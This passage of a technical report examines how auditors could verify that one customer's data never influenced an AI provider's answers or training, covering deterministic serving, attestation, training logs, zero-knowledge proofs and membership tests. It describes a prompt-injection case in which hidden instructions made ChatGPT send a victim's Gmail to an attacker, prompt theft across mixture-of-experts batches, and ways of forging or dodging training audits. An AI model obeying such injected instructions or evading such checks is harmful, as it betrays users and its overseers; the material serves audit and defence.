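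A provider that promises strict noninterference can prevent this with batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, such routines increased the time for a task from 26 seconds to 42. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes a version built into SGLang. Individual operations can slow down much more. *CoRun* (2026) measured a slowdown of up to 36.2 times for matrix multiplication, and instead pads requests so that the ordinary fast routines can run. *BlockLock* (2026) similarly fixes the shape of the batch, so the same routines always process a protected request in the same way.

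The slowdown from deterministic processing has shrunk quickly. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) observed that many fast routines are already batch-invariant, and that the variation comes from the software choosing a different routine for each batch. Their system holds constant the few values that determine this choice. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes.

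Mixture-of-experts models have a second problem, unrelated to rounding. Their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. In some designs, each expert has a fixed capacity. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes a scheme in which each expert accepts its highest-scoring tokens until it is full. With 800 tokens in a batch, eight experts, and an average of two experts per token, each expert accepts 800 × 2 / 8 = 200 tokens. If A's tokens score higher with an expert than B's do, they can displace some of B's tokens, which may change B's answer.

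In this case the effect depends on what A wrote, so it can reveal information about A's text. The same paper showed on a small two-layer model that an attacker who shares a batch with a victim can recover the victim's entire prompt. Batch-invariant arithmetic does not prevent this, because the model has skipped part of the computation for B's tokens. The provider has to keep requests from competing, for example by letting every expert process all the tokens sent to it. Xin and colleagues served a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with batch-invariant results, so the architecture does not rule out strict separation.

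### When A can have no effect at all

A provider can therefore achieve strict noninterference for the words of B's answers while the system is running. B needs a separate index, memory and cache, batch-invariant computation, and experts that requests do not compete for. B's request also needs its own source of random numbers, because the numbers B gets from a shared source would depend on who asked first. On the figures above, answers would take roughly 4% to 17% longer per token, and the provider would also lose the benefit of sharing the cache.

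Timing is harder to handle. Sun and Xiao show that a provider can in principle completely hide cache reuse on a single machine by releasing every answer when it would have been ready without the cache. Because the provider knows only roughly how long the skipped work would have taken, it has to add waiting time to every step that might contain reused text. Even then, B may wait longer because A is keeping the machine busy. To remove that effect, the provider must give B its own machines or a fixed share of time that nobody else can use.

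Deterministic serving also gives an auditor a much better test. The provider can run B's September question again on the same model version, with the same random numbers, without other customers' requests and with A's files removed from the index. If the answer matches word for word, A's data did not affect it through the running system. One rerun is enough to check one answer, whereas detecting a small effect of training took 196 complete training runs in the settlement example. The test requires a complete record of the original inputs, including the passages that the search returned. Under zero data retention the provider has no such record, and B's own copy of the conversation may not include those passages. The rerun also uses the same weights, so it cannot detect any effect A's data had on them in training.

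### Tools and code sandboxes

Assistants often write small programs and run them in a sandbox, a closed compartment on the provider's servers. In September 2026 the security company Check Point reported a way for two ChatGPT accounts to exchange data between sandboxes. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that OpenAI had blocked the sandboxes from contacting each other or the internet directly, but they could all fetch software from the same internal server. Any sandbox could attach notes to an item on that server, and any other could read them.

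An attacker who persuaded a victim to open a prepared prompt or shared conversation could pass hidden instructions to the victim's assistant and collect the results. In Check Point's demonstration, the assistant fetched data from the victim's Gmail and delivered it to the attacker's session while the victim saw an ordinary reply. medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) adds that the only visible hint was a label that appeared beside the reply after the assistant had read the data. OpenAI confirmed it had retired the server.

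This was the second such problem in a year. In March, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) described a hidden path from the same kind of sandbox to the public internet. OpenAI had deployed a fix on 20 February, according to Security Point Break's *ChatGPT Issue Could Have Enabled Silent Data Leakage* (2026). In both cases the sandbox itself was not breached, and the data left through a support service that the sandbox needed. An auditor should ask for a list of everything a sandbox can reach, and check whether anything on that list stores what one customer writes and shows it to another.

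Both findings concern deliberate theft. A's drawings are unlikely to reach B's answer this way by accident, because nothing reads the notes unless someone instructs it to. If A's data did arrive by this route, suspicion would fall on B or someone using B's account.

Ordinary tools can mix customers' data even without an attacker. Arceo and Narsing point out that assistants often log in to tools with their own credentials instead of the user's. A database tool that trusts the assistant may then return any customer's records to whoever asks. The tool should receive the user's identity with each request and check it. In *Systematization of Knowledge*, Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) recommend this for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting assistants to tools. They also recommend recording where each piece of text in the prompt came from. This record would be especially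 useful to an auditor, who could see directly whether any of A's text had entered B's prompt.

### Logs and leftover copies

Logging systems often collect text from all customers in one place, even when every other part of the system keeps it separate. In *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each department of an organisation its own copy of the model and its own document store. They reported that this design withstood 92% of 55 attack tests. The remaining risks came from misconfigured credentials and the shared logging system. The percentage is rough because there were so few tests, but the weak points are plausible.

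Customers may not know that a log exists. Ibrahim and colleagues found that LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer, wrote complete prompts to a plain text file by default. Their canaries were still in the file days later. They found no more after turning off one setting, and they found no such copies from Ollama, a similar program.

They also looked in the server's working memory. After 12 clients had used one server in turn, they recovered text from 11 of them, in 110 copies. They then changed the software to erase the places where they knew prompts were kept. This reduced the copies to 78, but text from the same 11 clients remained.

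A leftover copy of customer A's data changes B's answer only if a person or program reads it, such as a technician investigating a fault or a program collecting text for training. Logs can hold such copies, but the auditor needs logs because nobody can otherwise show which passages entered B's prompt. A provider can reduce this conflict by recording each passage's identifier and owner but not its text.

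### Remote attestation and stateless servers

Remote attestation gives the auditor evidence that the software the provider shows is the software that answered B, which so far the auditor has had to take on trust. When a server with secure hardware starts, a protected part of the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software the server loads. The auditor then sends a new random number, and the protected part signs it and the fingerprint with a key that the hardware can prove is genuine. Because the number is new, the provider cannot reuse an old statement. The auditor checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of software the auditor or others have inspected.

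Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, uses attestation to handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes the fingerprints of its server software in a public log that it can add to but not rewrite. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers running software from that log can read it. The servers are stateless, and Apple leaves out the tools its staff would normally use to look inside a running server. Google's Private AI Compute, announced in 2025, similarly checks servers by attestation before connecting a user's device to Gemini models in a sealed part of Google's cloud.

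Both designs mainly protect users from the company that runs the servers, but statelessness also helps answer the pump makers' question. If the server that read A's drawings in March kept nothing, it had nothing to pass on to B in September. An auditor would still need to check in detail that nothing was kept, because a prompt cache also stores data. Sun and Xiao report that providers keep cached results for between five minutes and 24 hours. The copies that Ibrahim and colleagues found in working memory also show how much text a program can leave behind when its programmers think they have erased it.

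Attestation identifies software but does not establish that it is correct. A server running the version of llama.cpp that leaked other clients' conversations could have passed attestation every time. A fingerprint also does not cover services outside the protected server, such as the package server in the Check Point case. A fingerprint can identify a model's weights, but not the data used to train them. Everyone relying on attestation must also trust the hardware. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server could extract secrets, including attestation keys, from chips designed to protect them. A provider usually has physical access to its own servers.

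### What 300 clean probes prove

Suppose that an auditor repeats Arceo and Narsing's test on a real service, sends 300 questions designed to draw out another customer's data, and finds no leaks. If the true leak rate is p, and each probe is independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that the test cannot exclude at 95% confidence, the auditor sets this equal to 0.05:

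(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The result is therefore still compatible with a leak rate of about 1%, or up to 10,000 leaks in a million answers. As a rule of thumb, the highest leak rate compatible with a set of clean probes is 3 divided by the number of probes, so lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 3 million clean probes. All 90 attempts to persuade the system to break its rules failed when the ownership check was on, but the true success rate could still be as high as 3.3%.

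This limit applies only to leaks that the probes could have revealed. Phi-4-reasoning-plus repeated the canary in only 1 of 50 restored conversations. If only one leak in 50 showed up in a system's answers, an auditor who found no canary in 300 answers could not rule out leaks between customers in about half of all requests.

The calculation also assumes that the probes are typical of real use. In a service with 1,000 customers, data could leak between 999,000 pairs of customers, counting each direction separately. Three test customers cover six of those pairs. More probes between the same three accounts will never find a fault that affects only customers whose files the provider moved to a new index last spring, or only requests cancelled during a surge.

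The provider must therefore also supply evidence about the design. Under Arceo and Narsing's assumptions, the ownership check applies to every search, including untested ones. An auditor can read the code to confirm that no search bypasses the check, and inspect the settings to confirm that it is switched on everywhere. Rushby's three conditions, which cover single steps of a program, give a standard for this kind of argument.

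Probing then tests the argument's assumptions, such as that the login system identifies customers correctly and that the database applies the filter. Repeating the probes on a copy of the system with the check turned off helps confirm that they can reveal a leak, as almost every probe did on Arceo and Narsing's unprotected system.

Code and settings change, often weekly, so the evidence applies only to the version the auditor examined. The provider should keep the attested fingerprint of the software that answered B in September so the auditor can check whether that software was the same version.

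## Showing that the data never entered training

Even if a provider reruns B's September question without A's files and gets the same answer word for word, A's drawings may still have shaped that answer through the model's weights. To rule this out, the provider has to account for everything that changed the weights, because a single unrecorded batch of text could contain A's data.

### From the document to the server

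The evidence begins with the provider's record of who supplied each item of training text, on what terms, and which programs altered it. An entry might show that a pump handbook came from a public library on 3 May and that version 12 of a cleaning program removed its page numbers. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what the record of a training run should contain, including the dataset versions, training code, settings, random seeds and hardware. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) presents a system that collects such records from training to deployment and uses trusted hardware to protect them.

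Searching the record for A's name will miss A's data if it was mislabeled, for example if an employee copied A's drawings into a folder of public handbooks. An auditor therefore needs to search the text itself and confirm that the provider has not swapped the dataset for one without A's data.

A commitment prevents the swap. It relies on a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same one. For a dataset of four documents, the provider computes a fingerprint of each, then one from the fingerprints of documents 1 and 2, another from those of 3 and 4, and finally one from those two results. It publishes only the last fingerprint, which is the root of a Merkle tree. To show that document 3 is in the dataset, the provider hands over that document, the fingerprint of document 4 and the combined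 fingerprint of 1 and 2. The auditor then recomputes the root and checks that it matches the published one. With a million documents, the provider would hand over only 20 fingerprints along with the document.

An ordinary Merkle tree does not allow such a short proof that a document is missing. *Zk-SNARK for String Match* (2025) describes a tree that does. The binary digits of a document's fingerprint determine its path through the tree, 0 for left and 1 for right, so each document has only one possible place. If the fingerprint of A's drawing begins 0110 and no document in the dataset has one that begins 011, the provider can prove that the branch is empty without revealing anything else about the dataset. The proof covers only that exact file. If the cleaning program deleted one space from the drawing before training, the original's place would still be empty.

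A commitment also does not show that the provider trained only on the committed dataset. To show that, the provider needs a log that records the weights before each training step, the batch of text, and the weights afterwards. Suppose a model has a single weight of 2.00, and batch 17 moves it to 1.95. If the provider had secretly added A's drawing to the batch, the weight might have moved to 1.97 instead, and the log would record 1.97. An auditor who repeated the step with the declared batch would get 1.95 and know that the entry was false.

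Repeating every step would take as much computation as the original training, so auditors replay a random sample. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) credits the idea to Jia and colleagues, who called it proof-of-learning. Its main drawback is that the provider must save copies of the weights throughout training.

The log ends with the final weights, so the auditor still has to connect them to the model that answered B. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* attaches the signed training record to a fingerprint of the exact files that the provider deploys, and remote attestation can confirm which files a server has loaded. According to *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), reliable records must show that the data, code, settings and models approved during validation are the ones in use. Providers often compress a model by rounding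 its weights to fewer digits, which makes it cheaper to run but changes the fingerprint, as when 1.9473 becomes 1.95. The provider therefore has to record the conversion so that an auditor can repeat it.

### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a system that writes such a log and replays some of the steps during training. They wanted researchers to trust each other's reported results, but the log can also help show whether a provider used a particular text.

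Copying billions of weights at every step would be too slow, so the system keeps a sketch of them. It multiplies each row of weights by a few fixed random directions and stores a hash of the results. Suppose a row contains the weights 2, 1 and 3, and the only direction is (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). The sketch is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.48 = 3.28. If someone raises the first weight to 2.5, the sketch becomes 3.58. To hide the change, they would also have to alter another weight, for example by lowering the second to about 0.53. With 20 directions, a change must alter at least 21 weights in the same row to stay hidden, so a random check of single weights is more likely to find it.

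The system also hashes the optimiser state, the running averages that the training program uses to decide how far to move each weight.

Each batch of text gets two kinds of hash. One commits to the whole batch, and the other fingerprints every run of consecutive tokens of a chosen length, so that an auditor can search for part of a document. For example, if the runs are three tokens long and the tokens are numbered 4, 7, 2 and 5, the runs could become 472 and 725. Dividing each by 97 leaves remainders of 84 and 46. The real system uses a much larger prime number, so different passages almost never get the same remainder. To look for A's report, the auditor computes the remainders for its text and searches the log for them.

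Every record in the log contains a signature and a hash of the record before it. If someone later changed the record of step 500, its hash would no longer match the one stored in the record of step 501. The system uses each signing key for only one record and then replaces it.

The system decides whether to replay a step only after it has recorded the batch and the weights before and after the step. It computes an unpredictable number from these records and a single-use value, and replays the step if the number falls in the lowest 1% of its range. The provider cannot limit its cheating to unchecked steps, because it learns which steps will be checked only after it has committed to what it did. In a replay, the system compares the sketch, the full optimiser state and one randomly chosen weight.

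For a model with 2.02 billion parameters, split between two GPUs, training took at most 19% longer and needed at most 11% more memory. A 30-day run would take up to 36 days. Liu and Sharma also tested attacks that inserted, removed or swapped training text. By replaying 1% of training steps, the system caught nearly every attack large enough to matter for poisoning (deliberately corrupting a model through its training data).

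In earlier work on proof-of-training-data, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) avoided much of the replay by relying on how a model briefly fits text unusually well after training on it. This can confirm that the provider used the declared text, but Liu and Sharma found that it does not reliably reveal undeclared additions, which the auditor has to rule out for the pump makers.

Liu and Sharma did not test any model larger than about 2 billion parameters, and some commercial models are hundreds of times that size. The provider also has to run the system during training, so it cannot produce a certificate for a model it has already trained without the system.

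### What the auditor has to see

Liu and Sharma set out three levels of openness and what a verifier can check at each:

| What the provider opens | Can the verifier check the full training data? | Can the verifier check that a given text was not used? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, procedure, settings and weights | Yes | Yes |
| Final weights | No | Yes, if the verifier has the text |
| Only the ability to ask the model questions | No | No |

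Customers A and B are in the bottom row because they can only send the model questions. A has the drawings but not the weights, while the provider has the weights but may not have kept the drawings. An independent auditor needs the drawings, the certificate, and both the starting and final weights. The auditor must recompute the sketch of the final weights and find it in the log, because otherwise the provider could present a valid certificate for a different model.

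Liu and Sharma's example settings use runs of 32 tokens, or roughly 24 English words. At that length, the auditor could not look up "214 °C" alone, and a standard safety warning could match without having come from A. The auditor also has to put A's files through the provider's own cleaning program, because a changed space can produce different tokens. Anyone who holds the certificate can test guesses about what the training text contained, so the provider should give it to the auditor in confidence.

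The auditor must also trust the starting weights. A model trained from scratch starts from random numbers, which contain no customer data, but a fine-tuned model starts from weights that may already reflect A's data. If the provider trained on A's conversations in April and fine-tuned the result in June, it could still produce a valid certificate for the June run. The auditor therefore needs a certificate for each earlier model, back to the random weights.

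The training program could also contain data. If A's drawings were written into its code, it would not need to read them from a batch. The system therefore fixes and measures the compiled program, and an auditor should question any program that is unexpectedly large.

Liu and Sharma assume that the provider controls the machines, the training code and the storage, but not a small protected program that computes the hashes and signatures. Their working version obfuscates this program, scrambling its code to make it hard to understand or change. A provider that broke this protection could sign any log it liked. Their theory calls for a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly, but this would be slower. They asked an AI agent, Kimi K3, to produce a false certificate that would pass, and it had not succeeded after eight hours. They do not present this as a full security audit.

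### What a 1% replay can miss

If the provider declared a batch containing A's exact text, the auditor will find that text in the log. The auditor needs replay to catch a provider that trained on undeclared text. If each step has a 1% chance of being replayed, and every replayed step that used undeclared text fails the check, the probability that k such steps all escape detection is 0.99ᵏ.

| Undeclared steps | Probability that all escape |
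|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.37 |
| 299 | 0.05 |
| 500 | 0.007 |

Suppose customer A uploaded 400 documents of 2,000 tokens each, or 800,000 tokens in all. A training step that processes 512 sequences of 2,048 tokens covers about 1.05 million tokens, so all of A's documents would fit in one step. If an audit checks each step with 1% probability, a provider that hid the documents in one step would pass 99% of the time. If the provider instead spread them over 400 steps, it would pass only about 1.8% of the time.

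One step usually moves the weights only slightly, so a provider that wanted its model to learn A's tolerances would probably need several. If the system replayed 1% of steps, ten undeclared steps would still escape detection 90% of the time. To catch at least one of the ten with 95% probability, it would have to replay about 26% of all steps, and to catch a single undeclared step, 95%. For a customer with little data, a 1% replay therefore gives almost no protection against a provider determined to cheat, but it is much better evidence against large-scale use of customer data.

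The provider must not be able to try again in secret. If it could, a provider with 100 undeclared steps would get a clean certificate in fewer than three attempts on average. Liu and Sharma's verifier therefore registers each attempt in advance and counts an abandoned run as a failure.

The formula also assumes that a replay catches every false step it checks. This is reasonable for ordinary training on undeclared text, which changes the optimiser state that the system compares in full. Liu and Sharma can prove much less about someone who edits the weights directly in a way chosen to escape the sketch. With 20 directions, such an edit might alter only 21 weights. In a model with 2 billion weights, checking one at random would find the edit about once in 95 million tries. An edit that small could hardly store A's drawings, and the sketch caught every edit Liu and Sharma found when they searched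 for hidden ones that changed the model's behaviour. Still, an expert witness should not present 0.99ᵏ as a proven limit for every kind of cheating.

### Could a provider write the log afterwards?

Kong and colleagues argued in 2023 that a training log might not prove that a record was left out of training. They showed that a model's owner, accused of training on a certain record, could produce a log in which the same model appeared to result from training without it. Someone who replayed the logged steps would get nearly the same weights. They produced acceptable logs for at least 98.8% of the records in a collection of handwritten digits and 87.8% of those in a collection of small photographs. The method did not work for outliers, records that differ greatly from the rest.

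Whether such a log passes depends on how closely the replay must match, since even replays of genuine logs differ slightly because of rounding on GPUs. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured these differences and compared them with the errors left by existing methods of fabrication. When every record in a batch had to be replaced, the errors in the fabricated logs were at least 10,000 times the largest difference for genuine logs at two common levels of numerical precision, and 100 times at the coarsest level. An auditor who has measured the differences for genuine logs can therefore detect these fabricated ones.

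Fabrication is hardest to detect when only one record in a large batch is replaced and training used low-precision numbers. Suliman and colleagues found such cases where the error was about as large as the honest difference, and others where it was ten times larger. A's data could easily be in this position, as one document among hundreds. But errors tended to be larger for records that the model predicted badly, and an unreleased seal design is more likely than a public handbook to be one of these.

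Suliman and colleagues discuss the position of Baluta and colleagues, who want auditors to accept no difference at all, since a computer that repeats the same operations in the same order gets the same result. Suliman and colleagues confirmed this on one type of GPU when they switched off the software's automatic tuning. On another type of GPU, the same settings gave differences of up to one part in a million in their measure of distance between weights, so an auditor with different hardware would have rejected an honest log. A provider can avoid this problem by training in deterministic mode and keeping the same hardware and software available for the audit.

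Even then, someone might find a different batch that produces exactly the same update. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding one is computationally infeasible for valid data, but they have not proved it. Both studies also used small models, and Suliman and colleagues' largest had under 6 million parameters.

A simpler protection is for the provider to send an outside party a fingerprint of the log every day during training. If A complains a year later, a newly written log will not match those fingerprints. A log without dated fingerprints deserves much less weight, especially if the provider first produced it after the complaint.

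### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Providers may refuse to show an auditor their weights or training data, but they could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that a model produced a certain output, proofs that the provider carried out each training step on committed data, and proofs that the training or its result has some property. To show which data changed the weights, the provider needs a proof of the training steps.

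These proofs take a lot of computation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training runs for a long time, uses randomness, and makes each step depend on the one before. Early protocols, from 2023, handled only simple models such as logistic regression. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image classifier. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 104 days.

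*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reduces the work by training only an adapter. Before training, the provider commits to the dataset, the starting model and the training rules. It then proves for each training step that the batch came from the committed dataset and that the update followed the rules. The system combines these proofs into one for the whole run.

Each training step took between 16.8 and 31.2 seconds to prove, depending on the size of the adapter, and the auditor could check the final proof in under 200 milliseconds. One of the datasets had 200,000 examples, or 3,125 steps of 64 examples each. Proving these steps in sequence would take between 15 and 27 hours, which is acceptable for a valuable adapter. The provider could use this method to prove that it trained B's private adapter only on a dataset that B had approved.

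The proof does not cover the data behind the starting model. The system can enforce rules about eligible sources, but the provider assigns the source labels, so A's text could be in the committed dataset under a false label. To rule that out, the provider would need a separate proof of absence. ZkAudit, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes, allows this kind of check. The provider first proves that the committed data produced the committed weights, and an auditor can later request other computations with a proof of the result.

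Akgül and colleagues also approximate some of the arithmetic and accept results within a tolerance. They acknowledge that a loose tolerance weakens the guarantee, for much the same reason that it helps someone pass off a fabricated log.

Proving the training of whole commercial models is still out of reach. Liu and Sharma mention a 2026 proposal for this by Peigné and colleagues, but describe it as a formal sketch that requires dedicated hardware. Instead of proving the training, Liang and colleagues have the provider commit to the finished weights. The auditor then chooses some text, and the provider proves how well the model predicts it. For the operations they measured, this took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) similarly proves the result of a membership inference test. In both cases the auditor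 can be sure that the provider reported the result honestly, but a low score does not prove that the text was missing from training.

### Paraphrases, ratings and text from other models

All of these searches look for A's text, which may have been changed before it reached the model. Suppose A's report contains the sentence "The seal failed at 214 °C after nine hours", and a program rewrites it as "Nine hours of 214 °C heat destroyed the seal". The two sentences share no run of three words, so a search for such runs finds nothing, but the rewritten sentence still gives B the temperature. A summary can be even harder to match, because it may reduce 40 pages to one useful number.

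A's ratings can influence a model even if none of A's words appear in its training log. If a provider trains a scoring model on conversations that A's engineers rated, the main model's log will contain only its own answers and their scores. Similarly, a filter trained on A's files could select which public documents enter the dataset, so A's data would affect training even though every document in the log was public.

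Text written by one model may pass a trait to another model even when the text never mentions that trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes an experiment from *Subliminal Learning* (2025), in which Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to owls, then trained a second copy of the model on the remaining numbers. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

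Gisler and colleagues tested whether this also happens with ordinary sentences. They told a model to love a particular animal and to paraphrase 1,000 sentences about unrelated subjects. Another model checked that the paraphrases kept the original meaning, and a filter removed words connected with the animal. Training a second model on the paraphrases increased its preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points and for eagles by 11.1. The effect was small for elephants and wolves, and for owls it could have been chance. Paraphrases of sentences that insulted dolphins still raised the preference for dolphins by 18.1 points. Someone reading the training text would have had no reason to suspect that it would change a model's preferences.

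The effect can be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found in open models that it depended on the size of the adapter and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the prompt. In one test, a model named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when these instructions matched those used in training, but in 12.9% when they were missing. The original model named it in 8.9%. Nief and colleagues could not examine OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which both Cloud's and Gisler's teams had used, because OpenAI does not publish how it works. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) did reproduce the effect of paraphrases on an open model, Llama-3.1-8B.

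*Beyond Owls* (2026) found that skills can also pass between models through unrelated text. A model trained to count letters answered unrelated instructions, and a second model trained on those answers improved its letter counting from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the first. The second model could already count letters to some extent, so the experiment does not show that an unfamiliar fact, such as a pump maker's secret tolerance, would pass in this way.

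The effect can be traced to documents used to train only the first model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), researchers deleted the sentences that expressed a belief from a growing share of those documents. The more documents they edited, the less the belief passed to the second model, and it hardly passed at all once they had edited every document. In the same way, A's files could have a leave-out effect on a model whose training data never included them.

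Better text matching would not solve this, because there may be no matching text. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where generated text came from and examining the model that wrote it. For a claim of non-use, a derived item should inherit all the sources behind it. A summary inherits the document, a score inherits the conversations that trained the scoring model, and generated text inherits both the prompt and the training data of the model that wrote it. If an April model learned from A's chats and wrote 50,000 exercises for a June model, the record for the June model must list A as a source.

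The provider would then need evidence for every model that wrote, scored or selected any of the training text, and for every model that did the same for those models' training text. Many older models have no such evidence. If one of them contributed, the provider can still promise that A's own text was not in the new model's training data, but it cannot prove that A's data had no influence on the new model.

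## Testing a finished model for signs of the data

If a provider has no usable training log or will not share one, the auditor can only examine the finished model. The auditor can measure how well the model predicts customer A's drawings, try to make it reproduce them, or look for a marker that A planted in them earlier. Auditors use the same tests to check a model after a provider has removed data from it.

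### How a membership test works

Training makes a model better at predicting the text it was trained on, and membership inference tests for that improvement. Suppose A's report contains the sentence "The seal failed at 214 °C". After the words "failed at", the model gives "214" a probability of 3%. The auditor records the probability the model gives each token in the report, takes the logarithms and averages them. Because some reports are easier to predict than others, the auditor also computes this average for a reference model that was not trained on the report, and subtracts it. If the difference exceeds a chosen threshold, the test flags the report as a member of the training set.

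Such a test has a catch rate, the share of training documents (members) that it flags, and a false positive rate, the share of other documents that it flags by mistake. Researchers often summarise both with the AUC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

### The missing false positive rate

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, argue that an outsider cannot turn such a score into convincing evidence against a commercial model. A must show that the score would be unusual if the provider had never trained on the report, which requires knowing what scores the report would get from models trained on the same data without it. A doesn't know what else was in the training set and can't afford to train even one such model, so A can't say how often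 the test would wrongly implicate a provider that hadn't trained on the report.

The usual substitute is to test documents that the model cannot have seen, such as articles published after its training ended. But these articles mention newer events, which alone makes them harder to predict. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) offers a way to limit the share of documents wrongly included in a list of suspected training documents, but it also needs documents confirmed to be absent from the training data, such as private files that the provider could not have collected.

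Another substitute is to compare the published text with versions that could have been published instead. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". A model that was not trained on the books would still give "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because the web is full of reviews and fan pages about him. This problem does not affect A's unreleased drawings until the seal goes on sale and catalogues describe it.

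The argument applies only to outsiders. Researchers who control training, as in a laboratory or some audits of differential privacy, can train models with and without the data and count the false alarms. A provider could do the same, but would have to pay for the extra training. Courts have so far had easier evidence. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* that the 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, about training on books, rested entirely on documents and the company's own admissions.

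### Three sounder ways to prove use

Zhang and colleagues recommend three kinds of evidence whose false positive rate someone can calculate or safely treat as negligible.

The first is a random canary. Before uploading a report, A lists 1,000 made-up part codes, draws one at random and inserts it. Later the auditor has the model score all 1,000 codes and ranks them by probability. If the provider never trained on the report, the model doesn't depend on which code was drawn, so the inserted code is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Its chance of landing in the top k of N codes is then at most k/N. If the auditor treats a top-ten rank out of 1,000 as evidence of training, the false positive rate is therefore at most 1%. The auditor doesn't need to know what else was in the training set.

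The calculation fails if the code carries useful information that other people might repeat, or if A chose it after seeing the model. Before the upload, A should give a third party the list and a commitment to the drawn code. A can also use a different code in each place the data goes, such as the business account and an engineer's personal account, so that a match shows which route the data took.

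The false positive rate of a canary test is known, but its detection rate has to be measured, because a provider's cleaning program may delete a meaningless code and keep the paragraph around it, or a model may see a code once without learning it. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes less conspicuous canaries and reports an AUC of 0.892. In one configuration, a detection was 73 times as likely if the data had been used as if it had not. These figures come from 36,000 simulated trials, and the method has not yet been tested on real language models.

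Watermarking spreads the canary through the wording of A's text. A secret key sorts the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and A's text uses slightly more green tokens than it would by chance. A model trained on enough of this text also produces more green tokens. In Zhang and colleagues' illustration, a passage that should contain about 9 green tokens by chance contains 28, which has a probability of about 7 in 100 trillion. They cite evidence that detection works when only 5% of the training text carries the watermark, but that is a large share for one customer to supply. A's 400 documents, 800,000 tokens in all, make up 5% of a fine-tuning set of 16 million tokens, but almost none of a training set of several trillion.

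The third kind of evidence is extraction, getting the model to output A's text word for word. A long passage of unpredictable text, produced from a short prompt that does not contain it, is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false positive rate as the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. If a 50-token passage had only two plausible choices at each token, there would be about 10¹⁵ continuations, and an auditor who tried 1,000 prompts would have less than one chance in a trillion of getting the passage by luck. A model that continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" provides no such evidence, because the sequence is easy to predict without having seen A's data.

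Extraction proves that the text was in the training data, but not that it came from A's account, because someone at A may have posted the passage on a forum. The auditor must also query the model itself rather than a chat product, which might have retrieved the passage from a document index. Describing a document's content is much weaker evidence than reciting its text. Authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise one of their books, but it could also have learned to do that from the book's Wikipedia page.

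### How often the tests succeed

Until recently, nobody knew whether membership tests did badly on language models because the tests were weak or because training on a document once leaves little trace. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models and used 128 of them for each attack with one of the strongest known tests. On models trained in the usual way, on each document once, the AUC stayed below 0.7 and was 0.553 for a model with a billion parameters. Repetition raised the AUC of a small model from 0.620 to 0.744 when they trained it twice on half the data. They also found no correlation between how easily a membership test detects a document and how easily someone can extract it, so failing to extract A's report tells an auditor little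 about whether a membership test would detect it.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came close to the comparison that Zhang and colleagues had called impossible for an outsider. They used OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose training data and data order are public. They built 7,814 pairs of documents matched for source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert. They then repeated a 50-billion-token stage of the model's training, with the chosen documents replacing 0.135% of the tokens. The official model was a near-perfect reference because it had been trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the replacements.

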